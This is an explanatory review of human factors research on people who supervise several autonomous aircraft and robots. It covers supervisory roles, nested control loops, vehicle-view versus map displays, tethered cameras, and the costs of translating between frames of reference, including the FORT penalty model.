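# Supervising teams of autonomous vehicles: operator viewpoints, situation awareness, workload and teamwork

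## What does a person who supervises autonomous vehicles do?

In supervisory control, a person gives goals to an automated system, watches it work and steps in when needed, rather than steering continuously as in manual control. Many aircraft, ground vehicles and boats now carry no crew and do at least part of their own steering. The people who supervise them, called operators, sit at workstations that may be in the next building or on another continent.

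Research on this job belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and staffing needs have motivated much of it. *Understanding the Effect of Cognitive Reference Frames on Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (Rabe and Hansman, 2016) describes the crew of the Predator, a US Air Force surveillance aircraft. It needed a pilot and a camera operator throughout the mission, plus two more people available for the landing, which is a bigger crew than a typical F-16 fighter needs. Armed forces would like to have one person oversee several vehicles instead, and the ratio of operators to vehicles also matters to companies that run delivery drones or plan air taxis. One American project, Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many*, aims for a single operator per three to six ground and air vehicles.

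### From steering to supervising

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the field its standard description of the job. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, he says the operator sends the machine goals, constraints, plans and instructions for contingencies. The machine reports its progress and any difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. It makes quick corrections itself, using its own sensors.

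This arrangement first appealed to researchers partly because it copes with delay. In the 1960s they were trying to control arms and vehicles, including one on the Moon, over slow links, and steering by hand works badly when the picture is a second or two old. The delay affects an operator much less if they send only the next goal. Supervision also helped when there was no delay, because avoiding a collision could require a faster reaction than a distant person could manage.

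Suppose one operator is using four small aircraft, A to D, to search hill country for a missing walker. The workstation shows four video feeds, one from each aircraft's camera, and a map with north at the top. An autopilot flies each aircraft, and software marks shapes in the video that might be a person. Aircraft C is circling a hillside and is currently north of the spot it is filming, so its camera faces south.

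Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, list Sheridan's five roles for such an operator. The roles usually come in a fixed order and may repeat during a task:

- Plan: before launch, the operator divides the hills into four areas and decides which to search first.
- Instruct: the operator turns the plan into something the computer can carry out, such as search patterns, heights and places to avoid.
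- Monitor: the operator watches whether the aircraft are doing what the plan requires.
- Intervene: the operator corrects the automation or takes over from it.
- Learn: the operator uses what happened to plan the next search better.

Chen and colleagues note that how much an operator has to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. For example, an operator who forgot to enter a radio mast during planning will have to keep checking on the aircraft that flies near it.

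In practice, the steps don't always follow this order. Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御における人の役割*, a Japanese text on the human role in supervisory control, describes two loops within the sequence. In the first, the operator notices something odd and keeps watching to find out what it is, but may miss or misread the sign. The second begins after the operator has switched off the automatic mode. The operator then has to work out how to deal with the problem, perhaps by giving the computer a new goal, and may misdiagnose it.

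In a separate short statement in *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as its own function, which brings the total to six. An experiment suggests that this distinction matters for design. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five experienced military operators each checked the health of five simulated aircraft. Every aircraft had 13 readings, which the operator compared with a paper checklist, one aircraft at a time. Each aircraft took about five minutes, so a full round would have taken about 25. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average, and the operators could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

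The researchers then put all the aircraft on the screen together and labelled each reading as intact, warning or fault. The check fell to two minutes per aircraft, and operators noticed most faults early, after about five seconds on average. They got no better at finding the source of a fault, which the labels didn't show. The sample was very small, and the same five people tested each version, so practice may explain some of the gain. It's harder to see how practice would help them notice faults but not diagnose them.

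Monitoring is difficult even for experts. In a study by Muthard and Wickens that Chen and colleagues review, pilots noticed only about 30% of the changes that should have led them to revise their flight plans. Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned vehicles for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*. They expect operators to move from watching vehicles and sensors to watching the goals and progress of whole missions, with one person using a set of automated tools to do what two or three people now do together. They doubt that existing workstations can support this, since many are already barely adequate for controlling one vehicle.

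### Three loops, one inside another

The five roles describe what the operator does over time, but not which parts of the vehicle's work the operator supervises and which the operator still does by hand. The usual model for that comes from *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of experiments with unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs). It divides control into three nested loops, each a repeated cycle of checking the state of something and acting to correct it.

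The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable and pointed the right way. A trained pilot does this largely by habit. The next loop is navigation, which means following a route, arriving on time and staying out of forbidden airspace. The outermost loop is mission and payload management. The payload is whatever the aircraft carries to do its job, such as a camera. In the search for the walker, this loop includes studying the video, judging whether a shape is a person or a sheep and deciding which valley to try next. Cummings and colleagues thought, in 2007, that automation could not in general make the judgements this loop requires.

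Health monitoring, which means checking fuel, engines, radio links and so on, spans all three. People do it only now and then, and give it the lowest priority when they are under pressure.

The loops are nested, so each one depends on those inside it. An aircraft that has stalled can't follow a route, and one that has lost its route will film the wrong place. When the operator can't attend to every loop, flight control has to come first.

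If the autopilot on aircraft C fails, the operator has to fly it by hand, correcting for every gust without stopping to study a map. Cummings and colleagues write that hand-flying leaves "little spare mental capacity", and in the four-aircraft search the operator needs what remains for C's route and camera and for everything to do with A, B and D. A second autopilot failure would be worse, because the operator would then have two innermost loops to control at once, both taking priority over everything else. Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who ran out of capacity or used it on the wrong loop.

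Every experiment in their review automated the innermost loop, though none of the researchers discussed the choice. The largest number of vehicles that one person handled ranged from one to twelve. The low figure comes from a condition in which the operator navigated and operated the camera without help, so automatic flight control was clearly not enough by itself. The high figure comes from a study of Tomahawk missiles, which did all their own flying and navigating. Because none of the studies included hand-flying, they can't measure how much it burdens the operator. They show that researchers took that burden for granted. The case for automating the innermost loop rests more on the crashes and on older psychological work, which found that people cannot do several fast tasks at once.

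Porat and colleagues quote a partial counterexample from John Senders, who recalled that Henry Birmingham had demonstrated, decades earlier, one person steering two complicated systems at once. The person used a "quickened" display, which takes account of how fast a system is moving as well as where it is, and so shows the effect of a correction sooner. Senders mentions only steering, with no video to search or routes to plan at the same time. Good displays can probably make the innermost loop less demanding than Cummings and colleagues imply, but it is unclear whether they would leave the operator enough attention for a search. A designer with a working autopilot has little reason to find out. Cummings and colleagues point out that by 2007 all unmanned aircraft could fly themselves in this sense, and that the conviction that a human ought to "fly" held some organisations back.

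Taking the operator out of the inner loops does not reduce the work in the outermost one. Rabe and Hansman report that the US Air Force bought a control station from which one pilot could control four aircraft, but it still needed four camera operators, and the pilot would have had to coordinate with all of them. In a study by Porat and colleagues, experienced operators could supervise up to 15 aircraft when they only monitored the aircraft's health, but could manage the mission and payload of no more than three. A figure for how many vehicles one person can handle therefore means little unless it is clear which loops the person is working in. The operator in the walker search has four cameras and no camera crew, which is one more than Porat and colleagues' limit, so the software that marks possible sightings will have to take on some of the camera work.

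### What a designer can change

Suppose the software marks a shape at the left edge of aircraft C's picture, and the operator wants to send aircraft B for a closer look. The operator must first find the place on the map, where east is to the right. C's camera is facing south, which, according to Rabe and Hansman, puts north at the bottom of the picture, east at the left, south at the top and west at the right. The shape on the left of the video therefore belongs on the right of the map. This relation will soon change, because the picture turns as C circles. By the time C is south of the hillside, the picture and the map will both have north at the top.

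The map and the video have different frames of reference. A frame of reference is the position and direction from which a person describes locations or a display shows them. The video feed is an egocentric display, which shows the scene from the vehicle, while the map is an exocentric display, which shows the vehicle and its surroundings from outside.

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Here, the operator could see the shape, realise that it lies in an area B has already searched, and expect it to disappear behind a ridge as C flies on. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Matching one picture to the map may take a modest share, while matching four turning pictures may take much more. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from offering options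 to acting without asking. The software might list several routes for B, propose one and wait for approval, or send B off unless the operator objects in time.

A designer can change all of these, but seldom one at a time. In *Exploring the Dimensions of Egocentricity in Aircraft Navigation Displays*, Wickens and Prevett (1995) proposed that more egocentric displays are better for local guidance and less egocentric ones for awareness of the wider area. They tested the idea with 40 pilots flying simulated landings. If they are right, a workstation that gives most of its screen to the video will help the operator follow a gully but make it harder to keep track of the other three aircraft.

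Automation brings a similar conflict. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Cummings and Mitchell, set up much like the walker search, in which operators controlled four simulated aircraft on missions against targets, with different levels of automation. Operators perceived and understood the situation best when the computer acted unless they vetoed it, though they were not best at anticipating what would come next. They also destroyed more targets by mistake at that level than with less automation. When events forced a lot of replanning, operators performed worst with the level closest to one where the computer asks for approval before acting, apparently because they had too much to take in. Whether a designer would choose the veto therefore depends on whether they judge it by operators' perception and understanding or by the number of targets destroyed by mistake.

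Designers can draw on a theory for most of these choices. Research on frames of reference is relevant to which view to show and which way up to show it. Research on situation awareness covers what information the operator needs, research on workload covers how many vehicles to assign, and research on levels of automation covers what to delegate. None of this research gives designers a way to decide how much extra workload is worth accepting for one fewer missed sighting. In practice, designers need to know which theory helps with which decision, and how often its predictions have matched operators' measured behavior.

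## Should the display show the view from the vehicle or the view from outside it?

The workstation in the walker search has limited screen space, so its designer has to decide whether to make the video feeds or the map large. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, did much of the research on this question. If he and Prevett are right, the choice depends on whether steering or awareness of the wider area matters more at the time. A tethered view, which follows a short distance behind and above the vehicle, is a compromise between the video and the map.

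The case for the egocentric view is partly geometric. Suppose aircraft B is following a gully and has drifted 10 m to the left of its planned line. Seen from B's nose, a point on that line 100 m ahead is nearly 6 degrees off centre, which is easy to notice. From an outside camera 3 km away, the same 10 m covers at most a fifth of a degree. The view from the nose also makes the correction obvious, because the line is on the right and B must go right. Wickens (2002), in *Spatial Awareness Biases*, a review of how displays mislead pilots, adds that people correct an error sooner when it looks large, because it seems more urgent. He doesn't find this effect in every experiment, because people are fairly good at adjusting their steering to the scale of a display.

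To choose the next valley to search, the operator needs to know where all four aircraft are, what they have already covered and what lies behind them. Any one camera shows almost none of this.

"Egocentric" also covers more than one design choice. In *Perspective Displays and Frame-of-Reference*, a master's thesis that Wickens supervised, Prevett (1994) distinguishes the camera's position from whether it moves with the aircraft and whether it tilts with it. A tethered camera sits outside the aircraft but moves with it, so its position is exocentric and its movement is egocentric.

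Real jobs usually involve several tasks. In *Frame of Reference Effects on Scientific Visualization Subtasks*, McCormick, Wickens and colleagues (1998) split the use of a 3D scene into search, travel, local judgements and global judgements. The operator in the hills could need to do all four within a minute: spot a shape, send B to it, decide whether the shape is beside a wall or on top of it, and work out which areas B's detour leaves uncovered. If Wickens is right, no single view will be best for all four.

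### What the view from the vehicle leaves out

A camera with a 30-degree field of view covers a twelfth of the horizon. Researchers call the effect of this narrow view the "keyhole" or "soda straw" effect. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, note that many robots send their operators only video, which makes it hard for them to tell how close the robot is to obstacles.

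Terwilliger (2012), in *Effects of Visual Interaction Methods on Simulated Unmanned Aircraft Operator Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect with 150 people, who viewed a simulated scene from a parked aircraft. The scene was three screens wide and three high, with coloured shapes scattered across it. One group had a fixed camera that showed only the middle ninth. The other four groups could turn the camera, each with a different control. Terwilliger periodically stopped the simulation and asked questions such as how many blue objects there were. The fixed-camera group scored 55% on average, and the other groups averaged between 92% and 95%.

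The large gap was almost inevitable, because people with the fixed camera could not see eight ninths of the scene and so could not count what was there. The more informative result is that the four ways of turning the camera did equally well, within the margin of error. The participants also had no other task, whereas an operator who turns a camera to look at one thing stops looking at another.

Terwilliger reports that the Predator's movable camera stayed locked in position below 500 feet as a backup for the nose camera. The crew therefore could not look around during landing, when 84% of Predator mishaps had occurred.

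A second drawback of egocentric views is cognitive tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one part of a display and neglect information that is plainly visible elsewhere on it. Tunnelling is harder to fix with a better camera than the keyhole problem is, because the neglected information is already on the screen. Thomas and Wickens (2001) studied it with computer-generated terrain in *Visual Displays and Cognitive Tunneling*. Their immersed display, which placed the viewer inside the terrain, consisted of two views, and tunnelling occurred mainly because people failed to combine the information from the two.

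In 1999, Wickens's group compared immersed and tethered views, with Army officers as participants. The officers who used the immersed view were less accurate than those who used the tethered view, but no less confident. Wickens points out that a pilot who knows she judges distance badly can compensate by keeping further away from hazards, and he cites studies in which both ordinary volunteers and air traffic controllers erred on the safe side when judging how soon objects would arrive. The officers' confidence gave them no such reason for caution. An operator who is equally sure of what the video shows has little reason to check the map.

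### What the view from outside distorts

Exocentric views include the ordinary flat map, but much of the research concerns 3D scenes viewed from above. These show height and position in one picture, so the viewer doesn't have to combine a map with an altimeter. However, showing a 3D scene on a flat screen makes depth ambiguous.

Suppose aircraft B and D are 1 km apart, and an outside camera shows them both. The simplest case is parallel projection, which draws everything at the same scale however far away it is. The length that appears on the screen is then

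drawn length = true length × sin(angle between the separation and the line of sight).

If the line from B to D runs straight across the view, the angle is 90 degrees and the display draws the full kilometre. At 30 degrees it draws 0.5 km, since the sine of 30 degrees is one half. At 10 degrees it draws 0.17 km. If one aircraft is directly behind the other, they appear in the same place.

The operator has to infer the true length of a gap from its drawn length, but many true lengths fit the same drawing. A drawn gap of 0.5 km could be 0.5 km straight across, 1 km at 30 degrees to the line of sight or 2.9 km at 10 degrees. People could mentally rotate the line until it lay flat against the screen, but Wickens suggests that because this takes effort, they often treat the distance on the screen as the true distance and so underestimate gaps that run away from them. He cites an experiment in which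 tracking error rose steadily as the direction people had to control turned towards the line of sight. Most 3D displays use perspective because it looks natural, but it adds to the problem by shrinking distant things, so a 1 km gap 6 km from the camera appears half as long as the same gap at 3 km.

An outside view can also make movements in different directions look the same. If the camera is behind aircraft B and looks down at 45 degrees, a 100 m climb moves B up the screen by the equivalent of 71 m. Flying 100 m forward while the camera stays put moves B up the screen by the same distance. The operator cannot tell a climb from forward movement unless something else in the picture shows B's height.

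Raising the camera's angle makes the display shorten forward distances less and heights more. From 30 degrees above the horizontal, the display draws heights at 87% of their true size and forward distances at 50%. From directly overhead, it draws forward distances in full but shows no height, as a map does. Prevett reviews two tracking experiments in which people did best at 45 degrees, where the display shortens both equally, though in one of them angles from 30 to 60 degrees worked about as well. He adds that 45 degrees is too high if errors in height are more dangerous than errors in forward distance, as they usually are near the ground.

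The ambiguity hurt performance in some older experiments. Prevett describes one by Andre and colleagues in which people flew to a series of points in the air. They reached more points with several flat displays than with one 3D display, because the 3D display made it hard to tell when they had arrived. In another experiment, by Ellis and colleagues, pilots avoided other aircraft more successfully with a 3D traffic display than with a flat one, except when the other aircraft was coming head-on. The comparison slightly favored the 3D display, because the flat one did not show altitude graphically.

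Viewers of 3D scenes also overestimate slopes, so a level line that runs away from them seems to climb. Wickens attributes this to people relying too much on height in the picture to judge depth, because things further away on the ground usually appear higher and height is the easiest sign of depth to read. He and Amy Alexander used this bias to explain why pilots with a 3D traffic display tended to descend beneath an aircraft ahead at their own altitude. The other aircraft apparently looked higher than they were, and pilots with flat displays did not show the same tendency. In the walker search, an operator who made this mistake about B and D might send B down towards the hillside to avoid D, even though D was not above it.

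According to Wickens, the bias weakens as a picture gains other depth cues. Designers can add some artificially. Prevett's displays, for example, joined the aircraft to its shadow on the ground with vertical poles, and changed its colour when it was too high or too low.

The last distortion affects views from both inside and outside the vehicle. A wider lens eases the keyhole problem but makes objects appear in the wrong direction. For example, a screen 60 cm wide, seen from 52 cm away, fills 60 degrees of the operator's vision. If it shows a 120-degree view, an object that is really 45 degrees to the right appears only 18 degrees to the right. The operator would have to view the screen from 17 cm away to see the object in its true direction. Wickens calls this mismatch the virtual space effect. People who take the picture at face value will think that objects are closer to straight ahead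 than they are. A telephoto view instead makes objects seem too far apart.

### Forty pilots and five displays

Prevett's thesis describes the 40-pilot test in detail. The pilots had between 75 and 400 hours of flying experience, and eight were assigned to each of five displays. They flew four approaches to a runway with a joystick, trying to stay on a marked path. One display showed the view from the cockpit. Three showed the view from an outside camera that followed the aircraft from behind, above and to one side, at a different distance in each display. The fifth combined a flat map with a side view that showed height.

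Partway through each approach, the screen went blank and the pilots answered eight multiple-choice questions. Half were about directions relative to the aircraft, such as whether the runway was ahead on the left. The other half were about compass directions, such as whether the runway was to the north.

| Display | Camera distance in the simulated world (feet) | Width of view | Sideways error | Height error | Compass questions |
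|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit view | 0 | 130° | Lowest | Joint lowest | Worst |
| Outside, close | 10,000 | 120° | Middling | Highest | Middling |
| Outside, medium | 25,000 | 80° | Middling | Middling | Best |
| Outside, far | 70,000 | 45° | Highest | Middling | Middling |
| Map and side view | None | None | Middling | Joint lowest | Middling |

The results broadly matched Wickens's prediction. Pilots with the cockpit view flew most accurately but scored worst on compass questions. Their answers about which way they were heading were about as accurate as guesses, even though labelled arrows on the ground marked north, south, east and west.

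The results for questions about directions relative to the aircraft fit less well with the idea that each view suits its own kind of knowledge. The cockpit view should have done best on these questions, but the displays did not differ. Prevett's explanation is that all five displays turned with the aircraft, so even the outside views kept the pilot's left on the left. This is plausible, and if it is right, the camera's position may matter less for this kind of question than whether the picture turns.

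Prevett also concludes that the medium outside view gave better awareness than the flat map, but the evidence for this is weak. On the compass questions, the only reliable difference was between the medium outside view, which scored best, and the cockpit view, which scored worst. That result is little help to a designer choosing between a 3D scene and a plain map. The map was also better than all three outside views at keeping pilots at the right height.

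The experiment also doesn't establish much about how long the tether should be. To show the same amount of terrain at every distance, Prevett had to widen the view as the camera came closer. As a result, the close view had wide-angle distortion, while errors in the far view looked small and were hard to read. The medium camera may have done well because it avoided both problems, and the best distance could be different on a bigger screen.

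He also asked the pilots to rebuild the terrain afterwards from paper cut-outs. They performed so poorly with every display that he could not tell from the results whether the displays differed, and some pilots refused to try because they would only be guessing. Four approaches may have been too few to learn the area, or steering may have taken up too much attention.

Pilots with the cockpit view flew most accurately, but they rated flying as harder overall than pilots with the map or the far camera did. Designers who only ask operators which display is easiest may choose one that makes them steer worse.

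Prevett recommended changing views during the flight, using an outside view at higher altitude and the cockpit view close to the ground, where small errors are dangerous.

### A camera that follows the robot

The tethered view has had its most impressive results with ground robots. Nielsen and colleagues built a display that turns the robot's range-sensor readings into a 3D scene with solid-looking walls. The operator sees a model of the robot from above and behind, and the live video appears on a panel inside the scene, placed in the direction the camera is pointing. They compared it with a conventional display that put the video and other information in separate windows.

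In the first experiment, 32 people drove a simulated robot along set routes through a maze. With the tethered display, they took 212 seconds on average and had 30 collisions, compared with 249 seconds and 237 collisions with the conventional display. Another eight people drove a real robot among cardboard boxes in a laboratory more than 700 m away. They took 270 seconds and had 6 collisions with the tethered display, compared with 553 seconds and 83 collisions with the conventional one. They also rated the work as less demanding with the tethered display.

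The tethered viewpoint may not account for all of this advantage, because the new display also merged information that the conventional display kept apart and compensated for delay. It moved the robot on the screen as soon as the operator gave a command, without waiting about a second for the real robot's response. The delay compensation can't explain the whole advantage, because a later experiment left it out and people still finished between 19% and 27% faster with the tethered display.

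Another of the group's experiments helps to separate the effect of viewpoint from the effect of merging the video with the map. Twenty-four people drove through simulated mazes using the map alone, the video alone or both, with each type of display. With the conventional display, they were fastest using the map alone, and adding the video slowed them down. With the tethered display, they performed as well with the map alone as with the map and video together, and better in both cases than with any version of the conventional display. The map-only runs had no video to merge, so their advantage must come from how the tethered display drew the map. The viewpoint is the most likely reason, though the solid walls may have helped.

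In the corridors of a real building, 21 people did best with the tethered display when it merged the map and video. With the conventional display, they were no faster with both map and video than with video alone. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separate windows compete for the operator's attention, a hypothesis they say needs more study.

Video alone was among the worst conditions in the simulated mazes but did reasonably well in the real building. One possible reason is that the real robot automatically kept itself from driving into obstacles and the simulated one did not. The camera's narrow view is less of a handicap if the vehicle can avoid hitting things the operator can't see.

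That point matters for anyone supervising vehicles that steer themselves, because most of these experiments were about driving. The gains shrank when the job was to find things:

| Task | People | Tethered display | Conventional display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore and map a simulated room | 60, half on each display | 178 s, 5.1 collisions each | 272 s, 14.9 collisions each |
| Search a simulated cave for six minutes | 18, on both displays | 21.1 places identified, 4.8 collisions each | 18.1 places identified, 8.6 collisions each |
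| Search a real building for hidden objects | 18, on both displays | 40.0 s to identify each object | 44.5 s to identify each object |

The figures for the first task exclude people who got the robot stuck against a wall and never finished, 9 with the tethered display and 17 with the conventional one. In the real search, the displays did not differ reliably in the total time people took or the number of objects they found. Nielsen and colleagues think the tethered display helped with searching because searching includes a lot of driving. If so, the display should be less helpful to an operator whose aircraft fly themselves than the collision figures suggest.

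The tethered display helped people use a movable camera, which is Terwilliger's remedy for the keyhole. In an experiment with four groups of 44 volunteers, people drove through a maze and looked for flags down side corridors. With the conventional display, they took 250 seconds with a movable camera and 249 with a fixed one. They stopped at each junction, turned the movable camera, looked, and centred it again before driving on. With the tethered display, the movable camera cut the time from 181 seconds to 157, because people kept driving while they looked and didn't always centre the camera again. Being able to look around seems to help much more when the display also shows clearly where the camera is pointing.

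### Showing both views

If each view suits different tasks, it makes sense to provide both. *The Cyber-Physical Control Room* (Walker, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2024) presents a mixed-reality interface for remote robots that gives the operator 3D views from the robot and from outside it. In a mock disaster, with people and robots working together in the field, operators were 28% more effective with this interface than with a traditional one.

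That result is encouraging for the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the value of having two views. The control room was also immersive and three-dimensional, and either view alone might have produced most of the gain. To find out, researchers would have to give three groups the same equipment and sensor data, but show one group only the view from the robot, another only the view from outside, and the third both.

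There is reason to expect less from the third group than the theory predicts, because the immersed display that Thomas and Wickens tested already had two views, and people still failed to combine them. A second view helps only if the operator looks at it at the right moment and can match it to the first. Nielsen and colleagues dealt with this by putting the video inside the outside view, so that the operator had one picture to look at. Prevett's recommendation avoids the problem by showing one view at a time, but it relies on a landing having a predictable order, with precision needed at the end. The walker search has no such order. The operator may need a close look at aircraft C's hillside just as A is reaching the end of its area, and a display that switched to C's camera would remove the outside view, where the operator could have noticed that A was almost finished.

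## What does it cost to translate between a map, a camera and the controls?

Whichever views a workstation shows, the operator still has to work out how directions in one correspond to directions in another. In the walker search, the top of the map is north, but aircraft C's camera faces south. If C is circling anticlockwise, its nose points west, which adds a third direction. The joystick adds a fourth, because its left and right are those of the operator's body. In that case, to bring C closer to the hillside, the operator pushes the stick left, which moves C's symbol down the map and makes the hillside bigger in the video.

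The operator also has to translate what happens on the ground. In experiments by Rabe and Hansman, people watched a simulated suspect run across the video and reported the compass direction, since "left" would have meant nothing to troops on the ground. The correct answer is a sum:

compass direction = camera direction + direction on the screen.

Both terms are angles measured clockwise, the first from north and the second from the top of the screen. If their sum is 360 or more, the operator subtracts 360. C's camera faces south, which is 180 degrees, and a suspect who runs left on the screen is moving at 270 degrees from the top. The sum is 450, and subtracting 360 leaves 90 degrees, so the suspect is running east.

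A quarter of a circle later, C is west of the hillside and its camera faces east. Someone who runs left on the screen is now running north. In Rabe and Hansman's simulator, a full circle took 3 minutes and 12 seconds, so the picture turned almost 2 degrees every second.

### When the vehicle faces its operator

People who fly model aircraft know one form of this problem well. The aircraft's left and right match theirs while it flies away from them, but are reversed when it flies back. If it then drifts to their left and they push the stick right to correct it, it moves further left. Small, Oman and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling and Mitigating Spatial Disorientation in Low G Environments*, a report for NASA, call this a control reversal, meaning a control action that increases an error instead of reducing it.

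A north-up map causes the same problem whenever the vehicle flies south. In one of Rabe and Hansman's experiments, how well people kept to a circular flight path depended on where on the circle they started. They suggest this was probably because steering by the map was harder when the aircraft was heading south. They were not sure, partly because many people turned their heads to decide which way to bank, and so seemed to be keeping the aircraft's point of view in mind whatever the screen showed.

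A reversal is hard to spot in recorded data. According to Small and colleagues, an analyst needs a continuous record of the error and the control movements, plus an estimate of how long the vehicle takes to respond. They also treat hesitation as a warning sign, because an operator who doesn't move the stick when they should may be working out which way to push it.

Operators whose aircraft steer themselves will rarely face this problem, but it will arise suddenly if an autopilot fails while the aircraft is heading south. Aiming the camera is easier because left and right on the stick match left and right in the video, so the operator doesn't have to translate between them. In Rabe and Hansman's first experiment, people kept the camera on its target equally well whichever way up the picture was.

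### Turning the picture or moving the viewpoint

Few operators would do the calculation above. Many would use mental rotation, turning an image in the mind to match another that faces a different way. Rabe and Hansman cite experiments in which people had to decide whether a tilted letter was normal or reversed. Their response time increased linearly with the letter's tilt. According to Small and colleagues, a 180-degree rotation takes about one to two seconds.

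For maps and controls, they expect the effect of misalignment to be nonlinear. In the studies they review, misalignment impairs performance only slightly up to about 90 degrees and much more beyond that. This is because when the picture is 60 degrees out of line with the map, something that moves right on one still moves partly right on the other, but past 90 degrees it moves partly left.

As the misalignment nears 180 degrees, translating often stops getting harder or even gets easier. People seem to stop rotating the view mentally and instead use a verbal rule, "left is right, right is left", which works perfectly at 180 degrees but badly at 130.

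The direction of the rotation also matters. Drivers can follow a road map lying flat on their lap, even though the road is in front of them, because left and right on the map still match left and right on the road. Turning the map 90 degrees on the lap makes it much harder to follow. Small and colleagues therefore give a mismatch between forward and up half the weight of one that involves left and right.

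The operator watching C's video can treat the picture as an object and mentally turn it until north is at the top, which psychologists call object rotation. The operator can also imagine hovering beside C and facing south, with east on the left, which they call perspective-taking.

Studies disagree about whether it is harder to imagine an object turning or to imagine yourself moving around it (perspective-taking). *The influence of spatial reference frames on imagined object-and viewer rotations*, a review, reports that people tend to find object rotation harder, and suggests that they have trouble turning all the parts of an object together. By contrast, Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Kozhevnikov and Hegarty in which perspective-taking suffered more than object rotation at large angles, around 160 degrees. The tasks differed, which may account for the disagreement. People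 who were good at one were usually good at the other (the correlation was 0.69), and a designer can't dictate which method an operator uses. Small and colleagues assign the same penalty to both.

### North-up and heading-up maps

The oldest way to avoid mental rotation is to turn the map itself. A heading-up map, also called track-up, keeps the vehicle's direction of travel at the top, so a left turn on the map matches a left turn of the stick. A north-up map keeps a fixed orientation, which makes it easier to learn the area, plan a route and talk to other people about places. Rabe and Hansman report that pilots generally prefer heading-up maps, while navigators and mission planners prefer north-up ones. This fits Wickens's distinction between local guidance and awareness of the wider area.

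Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots could hold a map however they liked. About 60% turned it as they flew, and the rest kept north at the top. The north-up group was better at reconstructing the terrain afterwards, but no better at drawing a line back to where they had started. Since the pilots chose for themselves, the north-up group may already have had better spatial skills.

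The four aircraft in the walker search share one map, so it needs a fixed direction at the top, and north is the obvious choice. A heading-up map can follow only one aircraft at a time and would rotate whenever the operator switched to another.

Most surveillance systems add a north arrow, or just a letter N, to the video. Rabe and Hansman found no published test of whether this helps. Researchers at Clemson University had tested something similar, a readout of the camera's compass heading at the top of the image. It made people neither faster nor more accurate at saying which side of a building a car park was on.

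Rabe and Hansman proposed rotating the video so that north is always at the top. Earlier designers had usually rotated the map to suit the pilot, who sits in the aircraft and feels which way it is going. A remote operator can't feel this, and surveillance instructions usually come in compass directions.

### A model that adds up the penalties

*Left. No, Right! Development of the Frame of Reference Transformation Tool (FORT)* (Wickens, Keller and Small, 2010) presented a model to help designers predict, before they build anything, which of these mismatches will cause trouble. It applies to pilots, robot operators and surgeons who work through a camera. The 2011 report by Small and colleagues gives the details.

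The theory behind FORT counts up to 18 kinds of mismatch between two frames: three of position, three of rotation, and the speed and acceleration of each. The working model is simpler. For each movement of a control, the designer makes four choices:

- How the control moves: right, forward or up, or one of three rotations, such as turning a steering wheel.
- Where the display is, for example straight ahead, to one side or overhead.
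- How the picture responds. Something on the screen may move in any of 12 directions across it, come closer, recede, or rotate either way.
- Whether the control moves an object against a fixed background, like a symbol on a map, or moves the viewpoint, like a camera.

FORT then gives one penalty, from 0 to 7, for the mismatch between the control's movement and the picture's, and another for the display's position. The first penalty starts with the angle between the two movements, following the curve described above. It is higher if moving the control left or right produces a forward or upward movement on the screen. The model adds a point if a straight movement produces a rotation or a rotation produces a straight movement, another if the picture moves towards or away from the viewer, and another if the control moves the viewpoint. Moving the viewpoint also reverses the expected direction,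 because the scene slides left when a camera swings right.

For example, pushing a stick right to move a dot right carries no penalty. Pushing it forward to make an object recede carries a penalty of 1, because the directions agree but depth is hard to judge on a screen. If pushing it forward brings the object closer, the penalty is 6.

The same penalties show how a north-up map should affect steering. An aircraft flying north veers right on the map when the operator pushes the stick right. One flying east veers down, and one flying south veers left. The penalties for a rightward push are:

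| Aircraft's heading | 0° (north) | 30° | 60° | 90° (east) | 120° | 150° | 180° (south) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Westerly headings mirror these. The peak is at 120 degrees rather than 180 because the model assumes that an operator flying due south can use the "left is right" rule.

When a task needs several control movements, FORT adds or averages their penalties. Small and colleagues averaged them for a Space Shuttle commander approaching the Hubble telescope. The average penalty was 1.5 for looking up at the telescope, 2.8 for looking out of the rear window, and 4.6 for using a camera in the Shuttle's tail that pointed back towards the commander. The tail camera's penalty is highest for the same reason that a model aircraft is hard to fly towards oneself. These averages weight every movement equally, so if the commander mainly needed one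 movement, its penalty would have to be weighted more heavily.

The weakest part of the model is the size of the penalties. Hardly any experiments had varied several kinds of mismatch at once, so Small and colleagues had little basis for ranking them and treated most as equal. Some of the values are also odd. When a rightward push swings the camera right, the scene should slide left. In the table, the penalty is 2 for a straight leftward slide but only 1 for a slide 30 degrees to either side of it, while in the Hubble examples the penalty for the straight leftward slide is 1.

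Small and colleagues compared the model's predictions with other researchers' measurements of movement time and tracking error, and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.85. The fit is good but covers only the penalties for angle. They name two studies as tests, by Gugerty and Brooks and by Macedo and colleagues, but they had also used both to decide how far the "left is right" rule should lower the penalty. The agreement is therefore partly a result of testing the model on studies used to build it.

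Hoffmann and Chan ran a more independent test in *The Psychological Cost of Making Control Responses in the Nonstereotype Direction*. A stereotype here is the direction in which most people expect a display to move when they move a control. Hoffmann and Chan used data on these expectations for 168 combinations of control, display position and display movement to calculate the psychological cost of going against each expectation. Their costs differed markedly from FORT's.

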